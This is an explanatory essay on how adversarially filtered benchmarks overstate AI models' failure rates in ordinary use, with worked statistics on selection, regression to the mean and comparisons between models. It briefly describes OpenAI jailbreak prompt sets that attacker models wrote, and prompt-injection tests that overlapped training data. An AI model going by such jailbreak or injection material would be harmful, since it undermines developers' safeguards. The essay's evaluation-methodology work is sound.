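# Adversarially filtered benchmarks as evidence of typical AI model performance

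## What a benchmark score can tell, and why easy questions are removed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its language model GPT-5.5, reports that the model's failure rate for harassing content is 17.8% on deliberately difficult conversations and an estimated 0.056% of conversation turns in ordinary traffic. Both figures can be correct because they are averages over different conversations.

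A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to measure or compare AI models. Each item is a question, task or conversation. Knowledge benchmarks usually score the model's reply against a reference answer. On safety benchmarks, a second model often classifies the reply as following or breaking the developer's policy. The failure rate is the share of items on which the model answers wrongly or misbehaves, so a score of 0.95 is a failure rate of 5%.

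Ordinary use means all the requests that a deployed model receives, in the proportions in which they arrive. A random sample of these requests is representative, so the failure rate on it estimates the failure rate users meet. A set of items chosen any other way is not guaranteed to give a good estimate, because the failure rate depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Suppose that 99 in every 100 requests are routine and one is hard, and that a model fails on one in a thousand routine requests and one in five hard ones. Its failure rate in ordinary use is then about 0.3% (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2). The same model would fail on 20% of a benchmark of hard requests alone, and on about 10% of a benchmark with equal numbers of each.

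*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the share of a benchmark's fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, from "generalized accuracy", the share it would answer correctly across the broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. If the benchmark's questions are hard, generalized accuracy is accuracy on more hard questions, and even a very precise estimate of it may be far from the model's accuracy in ordinary use.

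Closing that gap requires what evaluators call external validity, which means that results under test conditions hold in real conditions. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to match the format, style and complexity of real requests as far as is practical. The advice is sensible, but a benchmark made up entirely of realistic requests can still contain far too many of one kind.

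### Finding failures and counting them

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes "two intertwined goals" of testing AI models before release. One is to see how a model responds under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to arise in real traffic. The other is to learn what kinds of misbehaviour the model shows and how often each will occur once the public has it.

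Software engineers made much the same distinction decades ago. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts "debug testing" with "operational testing". A debug tester chooses the inputs most likely to break the program, such as extreme values or heavy loads, so that programmers can fix what breaks. An operational tester gives the program the inputs it will receive in normal use and waits for failures.

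The second method rests on the operational profile, a probability distribution that gives each possible input *t* a probability Q(*t*) of occurring in use. The program's failure probability, θ, is the sum of Q(*t*) over every input on which it fails, and its chance of getting through N uses without a failure is (1 − θ)^N. If θ is 1.5%, the chance of 100 uses without a failure is about 22%. Testers don't know in advance which inputs fail, so they have to estimate θ. The simple way is to draw inputs at random from the profile and take the share that fail. Frankl and colleagues warn that if testers choose inputs in any other way, the chance of hitting a failure "bears no necessary relation to the failure probability in operational use."

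For a language model, the operational profile is ordinary use. Frankl and colleagues assumed a program that always gives the same result for the same input, but a language model may fail on a given prompt only some of the time. If it fails one time in ten, that prompt contributes a tenth of its probability to θ. The rest of the reasoning is unchanged.

They also worked through a small example of a program with six bugs, most of them easy to find but rarely met in use. One bug causes a failure in 1% of uses and each of the other five in 0.1%, so the program fails in 1.5% of uses. A debug tester with good instincts runs six tests, one aimed at each bug. Each test aimed at one of the five rarer bugs has a 50% chance of triggering it, and the test aimed at the more frequent bug has a 1% chance.

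On average, 42% of the debug tester's six tests fail, and the tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one bug. Six random tests from the operational profile have a 9% chance of finding any. But fixing every bug the debug tester finds lowers the expected failure rate in use only from 1.5% to 1.24%, because the tests nearly always miss the big bug. Fixing what the random tests find lowers it to 1.44%, though random testing is slightly more likely to bring the failure rate down to 1% or less (5.8% against 4.1%).

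Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, and six tests are too few for either method to achieve much. But the 42% figure illustrates a problem that also applies to AI models. It accurately measures how well the tester guessed where the small bugs were, but it would wildly overestimate how often the program fails its users. In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding failures and developers keep repairing them, but the program's reliability hardly changes.

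Debug testing is still useful. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it. Frankl and colleagues conclude that deliberate probing is the only method that offers some hope of improving very reliable programs further, although it cannot demonstrate how reliable they have become. They weighed bugs only by how often they cause failures and set aside how much harm each failure does. That harm matters a great deal with AI models, so a reply that helps someone plan an attack is worth looking for even if almost no conversation would produce it.

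### Saturation and the case for hard items

A second reason for preferring hard items is that they can still separate models when an easier benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score too high on it to be told apart. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent scores a perfect 1.000 in six of the eight categories of the company's standard test for forbidden content, and at least 0.988 in the other two. The company judged it to be on a par with an earlier model, o3, on that test. It then gave both models a new and harder set of conversations, later known as Challenging Prompts, and on threatening harassment ChatGPT agent scored 13 points higher than o3 (0.803 against 0.672). Anthropic (2026) also included new, harder tests of safeguards in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

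Leading models have also saturated tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several score above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was once the standard test. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though developers may drop a test for other reasons, such as cost or positioning. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, removed the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond from its main index, saying that models had saturated it. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists nine tests in the index, including only the "Hard Subset" of one benchmark, CritPt.

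In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R. They then computed exp(−R²), an index that approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation.

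Many benchmarks are saturated, but the figure of "nearly half" should not carry much weight because it depends on how saturation is measured. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if a test of *n* items had only √*n*, so 10,000 questions count as 100. This makes real differences between models harder to detect, so more benchmarks count as saturated. When they used the full *n*, the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The index also counts scores as saturated when they cluster at any level, not just near the ceiling. Five models clustered at 40% would rate as highly saturated, although Akhtar and colleagues' own definition would call this stagnation.

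Test makers argue for removing easy questions because an item that every model passes adds the same amount to every score, so removing it changes no ranking and saves the cost of running it. Suppose every leading model gets the same 950 items right on a 1,000-item benchmark, and on the other 50, one model gets 30 right and another gets 40. Their overall scores are 98% and 99%, which looks like a tie, but on the 50 items alone they score 60% and 80%. Removing the 950 items does not make the comparison more certain, because the two models still differ by ten items. The comparison becomes more certain when the savings are spent on several hundred new items as hard as the 50.

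*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that improvements are harder to detect when scores are already high. A rise from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does a rise from 98% to 98.1%. The paper estimates that a few thousand items are enough to detect the first rise under typical conditions, but that the second takes a hundred times as many. The factor of a hundred may be too high. The number of items needed grows with *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the square of the gap, where *p* is the score, and for two independent sets of results that gives a factor of about twelve. Even twelve times as many items is a lot of work when experts must write and check each one. The paper was about GLUE and SuperGLUE, collections of language tasks on which models came close to the maximum score within a few years, and scores on later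 benchmarks have been rising towards the maximum in the same way.

Hard items also give engineers more failures to study. If a model misbehaves once in 2,000 turns, a reviewer reading a random sample has to read 2,000 turns, on average, to find one example. In a set where the model fails one time in five, reading 2,000 turns yields about 400 examples. A test on which both a new model and its predecessor score 100% also doesn't help a developer decide whether the new one needs stronger safeguards.

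This is a strong case, and for ranking models and guiding repairs it seems to me-free of any serious rival.

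## How questions are selected because models fail them

Benchmark makers' own judgement is an unreliable guide to which items are hard for models, because models fail some questions that people find easy and pass others that people find very difficult. Many makers therefore test candidate items on one or more models and keep only the ones the models fail. This is called adversarial filtering. A model used to test the items is called the filter model (many papers say "adversary model"), and the items that remain are called the selected items.

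The candidate questions may come from an existing dataset, from people who write questions while a model answers them, from experts who submit questions through an automatic check, or from the public's conversations with a chatbot. Their source matters as much as the filter, because the filter can only remove questions, not add them.

### Filtering an existing dataset

The method that takes the least work selects from existing questions. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes in full an algorithm for this, AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering). The paper's main test case was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must classify the second sentence as following from the first (entailment), contradicting it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral).

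AFLite is meant to remove giveaways. Crowd workers who write thousands of items fall into habits, such as adding "not" to make a contradiction, and a model can learn the habit instead of the task. When Le Bras and colleagues showed the language model RoBERTa only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, it picked the right label 72% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

The algorithm works like this:

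1. Train the filter model on a small random part of the dataset (a tenth, for SNLI) and set that part aside. Use the filter model to turn every other item into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a weak classifier on the training part. It sees only the representations, and typically does no more than weight the numbers and add them up. Let it predict the labels of the held-out items.
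3. Repeat step 2 many times with fresh splits and fresh classifiers (64 times, for SNLI).
4. Give each item a predictability score: the number of correct held-out predictions for it, divided by the number of all held-out predictions for it.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided that they score at least a threshold τ (0.75) and up to a limit of *k* items per round (10,000).
6. Go back to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when fewer than *k* items reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

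Take five invented items from a larger dataset, and suppose that each of them lands in the held-out part ten times per round.

| Item | Sentence pair | Label | Correct in round 1 | Correct in round 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A dog runs along a beach. / The dog is not running. | contradiction | 10 of 10 | – | removed in round 1 |
| B | A man plays a guitar on stage. / A man plays a guitar. | entailment | 9 of 10 | – | removed in round 1 |
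| C | Commuters fill a train. / Nobody is on the train. | contradiction | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | kept |
| D | A chef slices onions. / The chef is cooking for his family. | neutral | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | removed in round 2 |
| E | People queue outside a bakery at dawn. / The bakery has not opened yet. | neutral | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | kept |

In round 1, items A, B and C all reach the threshold of 0.75. Suppose that the limit of *k* allows A and B to be removed but not C. The round 2 classifiers then train without A and the many items like it, so they no longer learn that a negative word signals a contradiction, and C's score falls to 0.5. They rely on weaker clues instead, such as an invented purpose ("for his family") as the mark of a neutral item. This raises D's score to 0.8, and D is removed. C and E stay in the dataset if their scores remain below 0.75 in later rounds.

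C survived only because of the limit per round, so whether AFLite keeps an item depends partly on the other items in the dataset. The classifiers also still get C right half the time, so AFLite can keep items that its classifiers sometimes get right. E's low score may mean that the item is subtle or that its label is wrong, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The ideal algorithm would search for the subset, above some minimum size, on which such classifiers perform worst. Half a million items have too many subsets to check, but the classifiers' expected accuracy on held-out items is the average of the items' expected scores, so removing the highest-scoring items round by round is a workable approximation. It does not guarantee the best subset, because each removal changes the scores of the remaining items.

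SNLI's training set shrank from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. A tenth of the pairs went into preparing the filter model, and AFLite removed roughly 400,000 of the rest in about forty rounds. A new RoBERTa model trained on the remaining pairs scored 62.6% on the filtered test items, compared with 92.6% on the original dataset. Training on a random subset of the same size lowered the score only to 88.3%, so the loss of data explains little of the drop. The repeated rounds also contributed, since the score was 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable items in a single pass with a single model.

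Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the algorithm may remove items that are "genuinely easy" along with the giveaways. One pair it removed describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, followed by "A man smiles." The answer is obvious, but ordinary use includes obvious statements like this. Removing giveaways makes a benchmark a better test of the skill it is meant to measure, but AFLite also removes easy items, which makes the benchmark less like ordinary use.

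AFLite can also filter only the test set. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the weak classifiers only on training items. They then applied the same threshold to separate test items, with no limit on removals per round. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test items.

Adversarial filtering began with the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. For *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) made questions from video captions: the model reads one caption and the start of the next, then chooses how the second one ends. The real caption supplied the right answer, and a language model generated 1,023 possible wrong endings for each question. In each round of filtering, the researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the questions and had it pick out the real endings in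 the other 20%. They then replaced wrong endings that the classifier had easily ruled out with ones it rated more plausible.

The SWAG filter combined four simple models that used stylistic features, such as the length of an ending and its most common words. During filtering, its accuracy fell from around 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then judged whether the endings were likely, unlikely or gibberish. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions, on which people scored 88% and the best models of the time scored under 60%. SWAG's successor, *HellaSwag* (2019), used the same procedure with stronger filter models, and people again removed endings that were meant to be wrong but seemed realistic.

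Swapping endings works only if a program can generate replacements. *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense problems, introduced AFLite, a filter that avoids this requirement by removing whole items. AFLite also saves computing time, because the large model produces its representations once and only the weak classifiers need retraining. *WinoGrande* started with 53,000 problems, used 6,000 to prepare a RoBERTa model and then discarded them, and filtered the other 47,000.

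### Writing questions against a live model

A filter can only select hard items already in the dataset. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write new ones. The task was the same as in SNLI, but with longer passages. A crowd worker received a passage and a target label, then wrote a statement that fit the label but was meant to mislead the model. The worker immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why and moved on. If it was right, the worker tried again, with up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.

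One passage described the assassination of a Mexican journalist. A worker wrote that another person had "laid waste to" him, which follows from the passage. The model classified the statement as neither following from the passage nor contradicting it, probably because it did not recognise the phrase.

Two other workers then checked the writer's label for each statement that the model had got wrong. If they disagreed, a third worker decided. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger filter model, partly on the statements they had just collected, and repeated the process.

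| Round | Filter model | Average tries per passage | Apparent model errors | Verified model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | 3.4 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, one picked at random each turn | 6.4 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | A stronger set of RoBERTa models | 6.4 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

The percentages are shares of all statements workers wrote. The third round also drew on news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides, which may explain why its error rate did not fall. The rate of verified errors on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%.

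Over the three rounds, 18.5% of statements were apparent model errors and 9.5% were verified ones, so the checkers did not confirm the writer's label for about half of the apparent errors. Some of those statements may have been ambiguous and others mislabelled, but a procedure that didn't check the writers' labels would have kept them all.

The test sets (1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items) contain only verified errors. The statements that the model answered correctly went into the training set, so the researchers published much of the data that most benchmark makers discard. Even so, these statements differ greatly from ordinary use, because the writers saw the model's answers and adjusted their next attempt. AFLite, by contrast, filters a dataset that already exists. The model's 18.3% failure rate in the first round was measured against people who were trying to fool it, had some practice, and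 could earn a bonus for succeeding.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this method into an open web platform. It started with four tasks: classifying sentence pairs as in Adversarial NLI, answering questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. In question answering, the model counts as fooled if the words of its answer overlap too little with the writer's. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, because the judgements are difficult. For positive and negative texts, the organisers found that workers wrote more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they started from scratch.

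Dynabench also continued Adversarial NLI with a fourth round, which used two models of different designs as filters. A dataset collected against a single model may just reflect weaknesses peculiar to that model, and Kiela and colleagues hoped that adding a second design would reduce this problem.

They call the average case "much less interesting" than the worst one, because a system must withstand the worst case if people are to rely on it in critical settings. That is a reasonable aim for a test, but it means the resulting error rates were not designed to describe average performance.

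### A gate for submitted questions

By 2024, fooling the leading models on academic questions took expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of very hard academic questions, with contributions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions around the world. Each question had to pass an automatic check before it could be submitted. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

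A contributor submitted a question and its answer. The system put every question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and put text-only questions to o1-mini and o1-preview as well. GPT-4o then compared the replies with the contributor's answer. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. All six models date from 2024, and later models score far higher on the selected questions.

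The multiple-choice rule appears in the paper in two forms. The main text requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing, while the other form allows at most one model to answer correctly. For a question with five options, the two forms are equivalent when six models answer, because one right out of six is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. They differ when four models answer, because one right out of four is 25%.

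The questions that passed went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who scored them and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews, and in a second round organisers and selected reviewers approved the best. Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, which let some faulty questions through.

The version of the paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the count at each stage:

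- more than 70,000 attempts at the gate
- about 13,000 submissions that passed it
- 6,000 candidates after expert review
- 2,500 questions in the public benchmark, plus a private set that the organisers hold back

An early version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had 3,000 questions. After releasing it, the organisers invited the public to report errors, had students fully solve a sample of the questions, and removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search.

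Fewer than one in five attempts produced a question that the models failed. The paper does not define an attempt, and one question may account for several, so this figure doesn't show what share of the experts' questions the models could answer. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the guidelines encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices, and try again.

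Retries weaken the filter, and this effect can't be seen in the counts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that every model misses a particular question, because their answers vary from one run to the next. A contributor who submits five equally difficult versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.8⁵). The accepted question then seems too hard for all the models, even though at least one of them usually answers such questions correctly, and it is unknown how often this happened.

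OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, used a much looser filter. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024), question writers had to replace a question unless at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. Declining to answer did not count as wrong. At first, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Near the end, the researchers replaced one of these with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions, so that the benchmark would also be useful for smaller models.

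A second person then answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person answered a random 1,000 of these, and Wei and colleagues used the results to estimate that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. They do not report how many questions the writers abandoned because the models answered them correctly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, has since cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong labels and evening out the topics.

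Some benchmarks still filter questions by whether current models fail them. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, accepted a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. Its guidelines also excluded questions that models fail for trivial reasons, such as mistaking a variable named π for the constant.

The exact rule greatly affects which questions are selected. If every model gets a question right half the time and their replies are independent, the question has a 94% chance of passing the SimpleQA filter (1 − 0.5⁴) and an 81% chance of passing the Leipzig one. As an exact-answer question for Humanity's Last Exam, it has a 6% chance of passing against four models and less than 2% against six. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which narrows these gaps, but the selections for SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam still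 differ greatly, even though both makers could say that they chose questions because models failed them.

### Collecting failures from real use

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts come from conversations that people had with its models, unlike the items described so far, which people wrote for a test or dataset. OpenAI introduced the test as Production Benchmarks, alongside ChatGPT agent, in July 2025.

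The conversations cover several languages and usually have many turns. At first they fell into eleven categories, including extremism, threatening harassment and instructions for self-harm.

In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI called the conversations "representative of production data" and said that it had designed the set to be more challenging. These statements would conflict if "representative" had its statistical sense, because a random sample of real conversations would be mostly easy. OpenAI probably meant that the conversations are realistic, in that real people wrote them in the way people write to a chatbot. OpenAI was clearer in later system cards, where it explained that it built the set around cases in which its existing models were not yet responding well, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

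The filter models are earlier OpenAI models, and conversations were selected because these models failed in them during public use. This has an advantage over the other procedures, because no one wrote the conversations for a benchmark, so none depends on a trick that only a test writer would think of. But OpenAI has not published which models' failures it used, how it found them, how many conversations it searched, or whether a person confirmed each failure before the conversation went into the set.

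The ChatGPT agent card gives a rough conversion to ordinary use for a different test, which measures whether replies to users with typically male and typically female names differ in stereotyped ways. OpenAI judged those prompts to be ten times as challenging as normal traffic, so it divided the measured bias by ten. It gave no such factor for Challenging Prompts, and ten would have been a poor guess for at least one later model, GPT-5.5, whose two failure rates for harassing content differ by a factor of about 300.

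### What the makers publish about discarded items

The table compares six of these selections. For AFLite it gives the settings for SNLI.

| Benchmark | Filter model | What an item must survive | Human check | Number of discards published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI after AFLite | Weak classifiers on RoBERTa's representations | Fewer than 75% correct predictions in the last round; about 58 predictions per item in the first round, about 30 in the last | None after filtering | Yes: the original dataset is public |
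| SWAG | Four simple models of style | Repeated rounds of replacement (wrong endings only) | Crowd workers rate the endings | Yes: 1,023 generated endings per question |
| Adversarial NLI | BERT, then RoBERTa models | One answer, which must be wrong; writers get 5 or 10 tries | Two checkers, and a third if they disagree | Yes: as an error rate for each round |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Four or six models from 2024 | One check by every model, all wrong (one may be right on multiple choice); retries allowed | Two rounds of expert review | Partly: attempts, but not distinct questions |
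| SimpleQA | Four replies, mostly from GPT-4 versions | At least one of the four wrong | A second person answers independently | No |
| Challenging Prompts | Earlier OpenAI models, not named | Not published | Not published | No |

The number of discarded questions matters because readers can't tell from the selected ones alone how often the filter model fails. Two benchmarks could each consist of 1,000 questions that the same model got wrong. If finding them took 2,000 candidates for the first benchmark and 100,000 for the second, the model failed on 50% of the first set of candidates and 1% of the second.

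The calculation requires separate counts of the questions filtered out by the model and those rejected by people. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the models. The 2,500 public questions are only 3.6% of the attempts, partly because expert reviewers then rejected many of the questions that the models had failed.

The result is also only a failure rate on the candidates. The candidates for Adversarial NLI were statements that people wrote to mislead a model, and those for Humanity's Last Exam were questions that experts hoped would win a prize. Neither set resembles what a deployed model receives, so even a complete record of the discarded candidates would not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

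Challenging Prompts are different because their candidates were real conversations. If OpenAI had searched a random sample of its traffic and published both the sample size and the number of failures it found, readers could have estimated how often the earlier models failed in ordinary use. If it searched another way, such as by starting from user complaints, readers would need to know that too.

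## How selection changes the measured failure rate

Adversarial filtering raises the measured failure rate by giving hard requests more weight than they have in ordinary use. Some items are also included only because the filter model happened to fail on that try, which makes later results look like progress.

### Two numbers that the score leaves out

Ordinary use divides into requests that resemble the selected items and all the rest. The selection share, s, is the fraction that resembles them. The model fails on a fraction R_selected of these requests and on a fraction R_rest of the others. A random request can therefore lead to a failure by two routes, and adding their probabilities gives the failure rate in ordinary use, R:

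R = s × R_selected + (1 − s) × R_rest

Suppose 1% of ordinary requests resemble the selected items, and a model fails on 20% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 10,000 resemble the selected items and produce 2,000 failures, while the other 990,000 produce 99. The overall failure rate is therefore about 0.21%, and the benchmark's 20% is about 95 times the overall rate. But the requests that resemble the selected items cause about 95% of all failures, so the benchmark is still useful to a developer looking for things to fix.

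If a developer publishes only the 20% failure rate on the selected items, readers don't know s or R_rest. The table shows the ordinary failure rate for a few values of each, keeping the rate on the selected items at 20%.

| Selection share | R_rest = 0.01% | R_rest = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 1.02% |
| 1% | 0.21% | 1.19% |
| 10% | 2.01% | 2.90% |

The lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of nearly 100, but the benchmark score is the same for both. Recovering R requires some information about ordinary use.

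A model's benchmark score can improve while its ordinary failure rate gets worse. For example, if a new model halves R_selected to 10% but R_rest rises from 0.01% to 0.15%, the ordinary failure rate rises from 0.21% to 0.25%. The rise in R_rest is easy to miss because it amounts to about one extra failure per 700 requests of the kind the benchmark leaves out.

A fixed factor cannot convert one rate into the other either, because the ratio of R to R_selected is s + (1 − s) × R_rest / R_selected, which changes whenever a model improves more on one kind of request than on the other. In the example above, R_selected is 95 times R. If a later model fails on only 1% of the selected items and R_rest stays at 0.01%, R_selected is 50 times R. OpenAI divides the result of its gender stereotype test by ten. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the test consists of more than 600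 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, showed high rates of bias. A factor that suits GPT-4o-mini may not suit its successors.

When a developer publishes both R and R_selected, readers can calculate an upper limit for s. Failures on requests that resemble the selected items are a subset of all failures, so s is at most R / R_selected. For harassing content, GPT-5.5 has an R of 0.056% and an R_selected of 17.8%, so s is at most 0.31%, or about one conversation turn in 320.

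This ceiling is only as reliable as the two rates, and R_selected can change a lot when a developer revises the test. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI merged its harassment and hate categories, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on the merged set, which means R_selected was zero. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. When R_selected is zero, s has no ceiling, and any harassing replies that remain in ordinary use must come from requests unlike the ones in the test.

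### Retesting a model that has not changed

R_selected has to be measured on a new run. Items entered the benchmark only if the filter model failed them, so its original answers to those items always give a failure rate of 100%. On a new run it will usually pass some of them, because language models vary their answers from one try to the next.

Each item has its own failure probability *p*, the fraction of tries on which the model fails. Most items are easy and a few are hard. A Beta distribution conveniently describes this spread. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), and its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.9, the mean failure probability is 5%. About 69% of items have a failure probability below 1%, and about 2% have one above 50%.

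Now run the model once on each item and keep the failures. An item gets through this filter with probability *p*, so hard items are over-represented among those kept. Multiplying the density by *p* turns the distribution into a Beta with *a* + 1 in place of *a*, and the expected failure rate on a retest is its mean:

(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1) = 1.1 / 3 ≈ 37%

With 100,000 items and two tries at each, the expected counts are as follows.

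| | Fails second try | Passes second try | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed first try (kept) | 1,833 | 3,167 | 5,000 |
| Passed first try (discarded) | 3,167 | 91,833 | 95,000 |
| All items | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The model fails 5,000 times on each try, so its overall failure rate has not changed. On the 5,000 selected items, though, its failure rate drops from 100% to 37%. The other 3,167 failures on the second try are on discarded items. This drop is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of items chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when tested again.

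A stricter filter reduces the effect but keeps fewer items. After *k* failures in *k* tries, the expected failure rate on the next try is (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *k*). The table uses the same distribution and adds a looser rule like SimpleQA's.

| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept out of 100,000 | Failure rate on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in four tries | 12,253 | 29% |
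| One failure in one try | 5,000 | 37% |
| Two failures in two tries | 1,833 | 53% |
| Three failures in three tries | 963 | 62% |

Even after three failures in a row, an unchanged model passes 38% of the items on the next try.

These percentages depend on the assumed spread. If the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes a given item, luck has little effect on the result. With the same mean of 5% but *a* + *b* = 0.2, items that failed once have an expected failure rate of 84% on the retest. If items are more alike, with *a* + *b* = 20, the expected rate is less than 10%. A developer can find out which case applies by running each candidate item several times.

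Regression to the mean also complicates estimating the selection share. Suppose 1% of requests are about drug doses, and a model's failures on them follow the distribution above. If a benchmark consists of dose questions the model failed once, the model fails on 37% of the benchmark but only 5% of dose questions in general. Putting 37% into the formula with s = 1% would overstate the failures from dose questions about sevenfold. The share has to count only requests as hard as the selected items, rather than all requests on the same topic.

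### Testing a new model on its predecessor's failures

Developers often collect the failures of an old model, A, and test its replacement, B, on them. Suppose B is exactly as good as A, so that both fail on 5% of all items and have the same spread of easy and hard ones. If the benchmark consists of items that A failed in a single attempt, B's expected failure rate on it is the average of *p*_A × *p*_B over all items, divided by the average of *p*_A, where *p*_A and *p*_B are each model's probability of failing a given item.

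If B has the same failure probability as A on every item, it fails on 37% of the benchmark, as A does on a retest. If B's failure probabilities are unrelated to A's, the selection doesn't affect B's failure rate, which is 5%. Real models fall between these extremes. In the table, B shares A's failure probability on some fraction of items and has an unrelated one, drawn from the same distribution, on the rest.

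| Items on which B shares A's failure probability | A's rate when rerun | B's rate | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 37% | none |
| 90% | 37% | 33.5% | 9% |
| 50% | 37% | 21% | 43% |
| 0% | 37% | 5% | 86% |

The comparison is much worse without a rerun, because A's recorded failure rate is 100%. Rerunning A removes the part of the bias that comes from luck. The rest remains because the items are A's weak points, and no one searched for B's. A benchmark made from B's failures would favor A by the same amount.

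In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges this bias in one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The company assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than the new model, Astra, which OpenAI calls "expected" because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

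Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps rule out the possibility that Astra had learned the attacks, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, because this attacker also targeted older models. OpenAI's multi-turn test is a better comparison because its attackers adapt their strategy to each model's answers. Astra also did better than its predecessors on that test, so the improvement is probably real, though the fixed set of prompts likely exaggerates its size.

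Training on the collected failures adds another bias. OpenAI admitted in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card that two of its tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads) were splits of the data it had used for training, and so did not measure how the model handles new attacks. A model trained this way may really improve on the selected items without improving on anything else.

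### Conversations that users flagged as wrong

OpenAI's main test of factual accuracy consists of anonymised ChatGPT conversations selected because users of earlier models had flagged them as containing factual errors. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that, compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be factually correct on this test, and its responses contained a factual error 3% less often.

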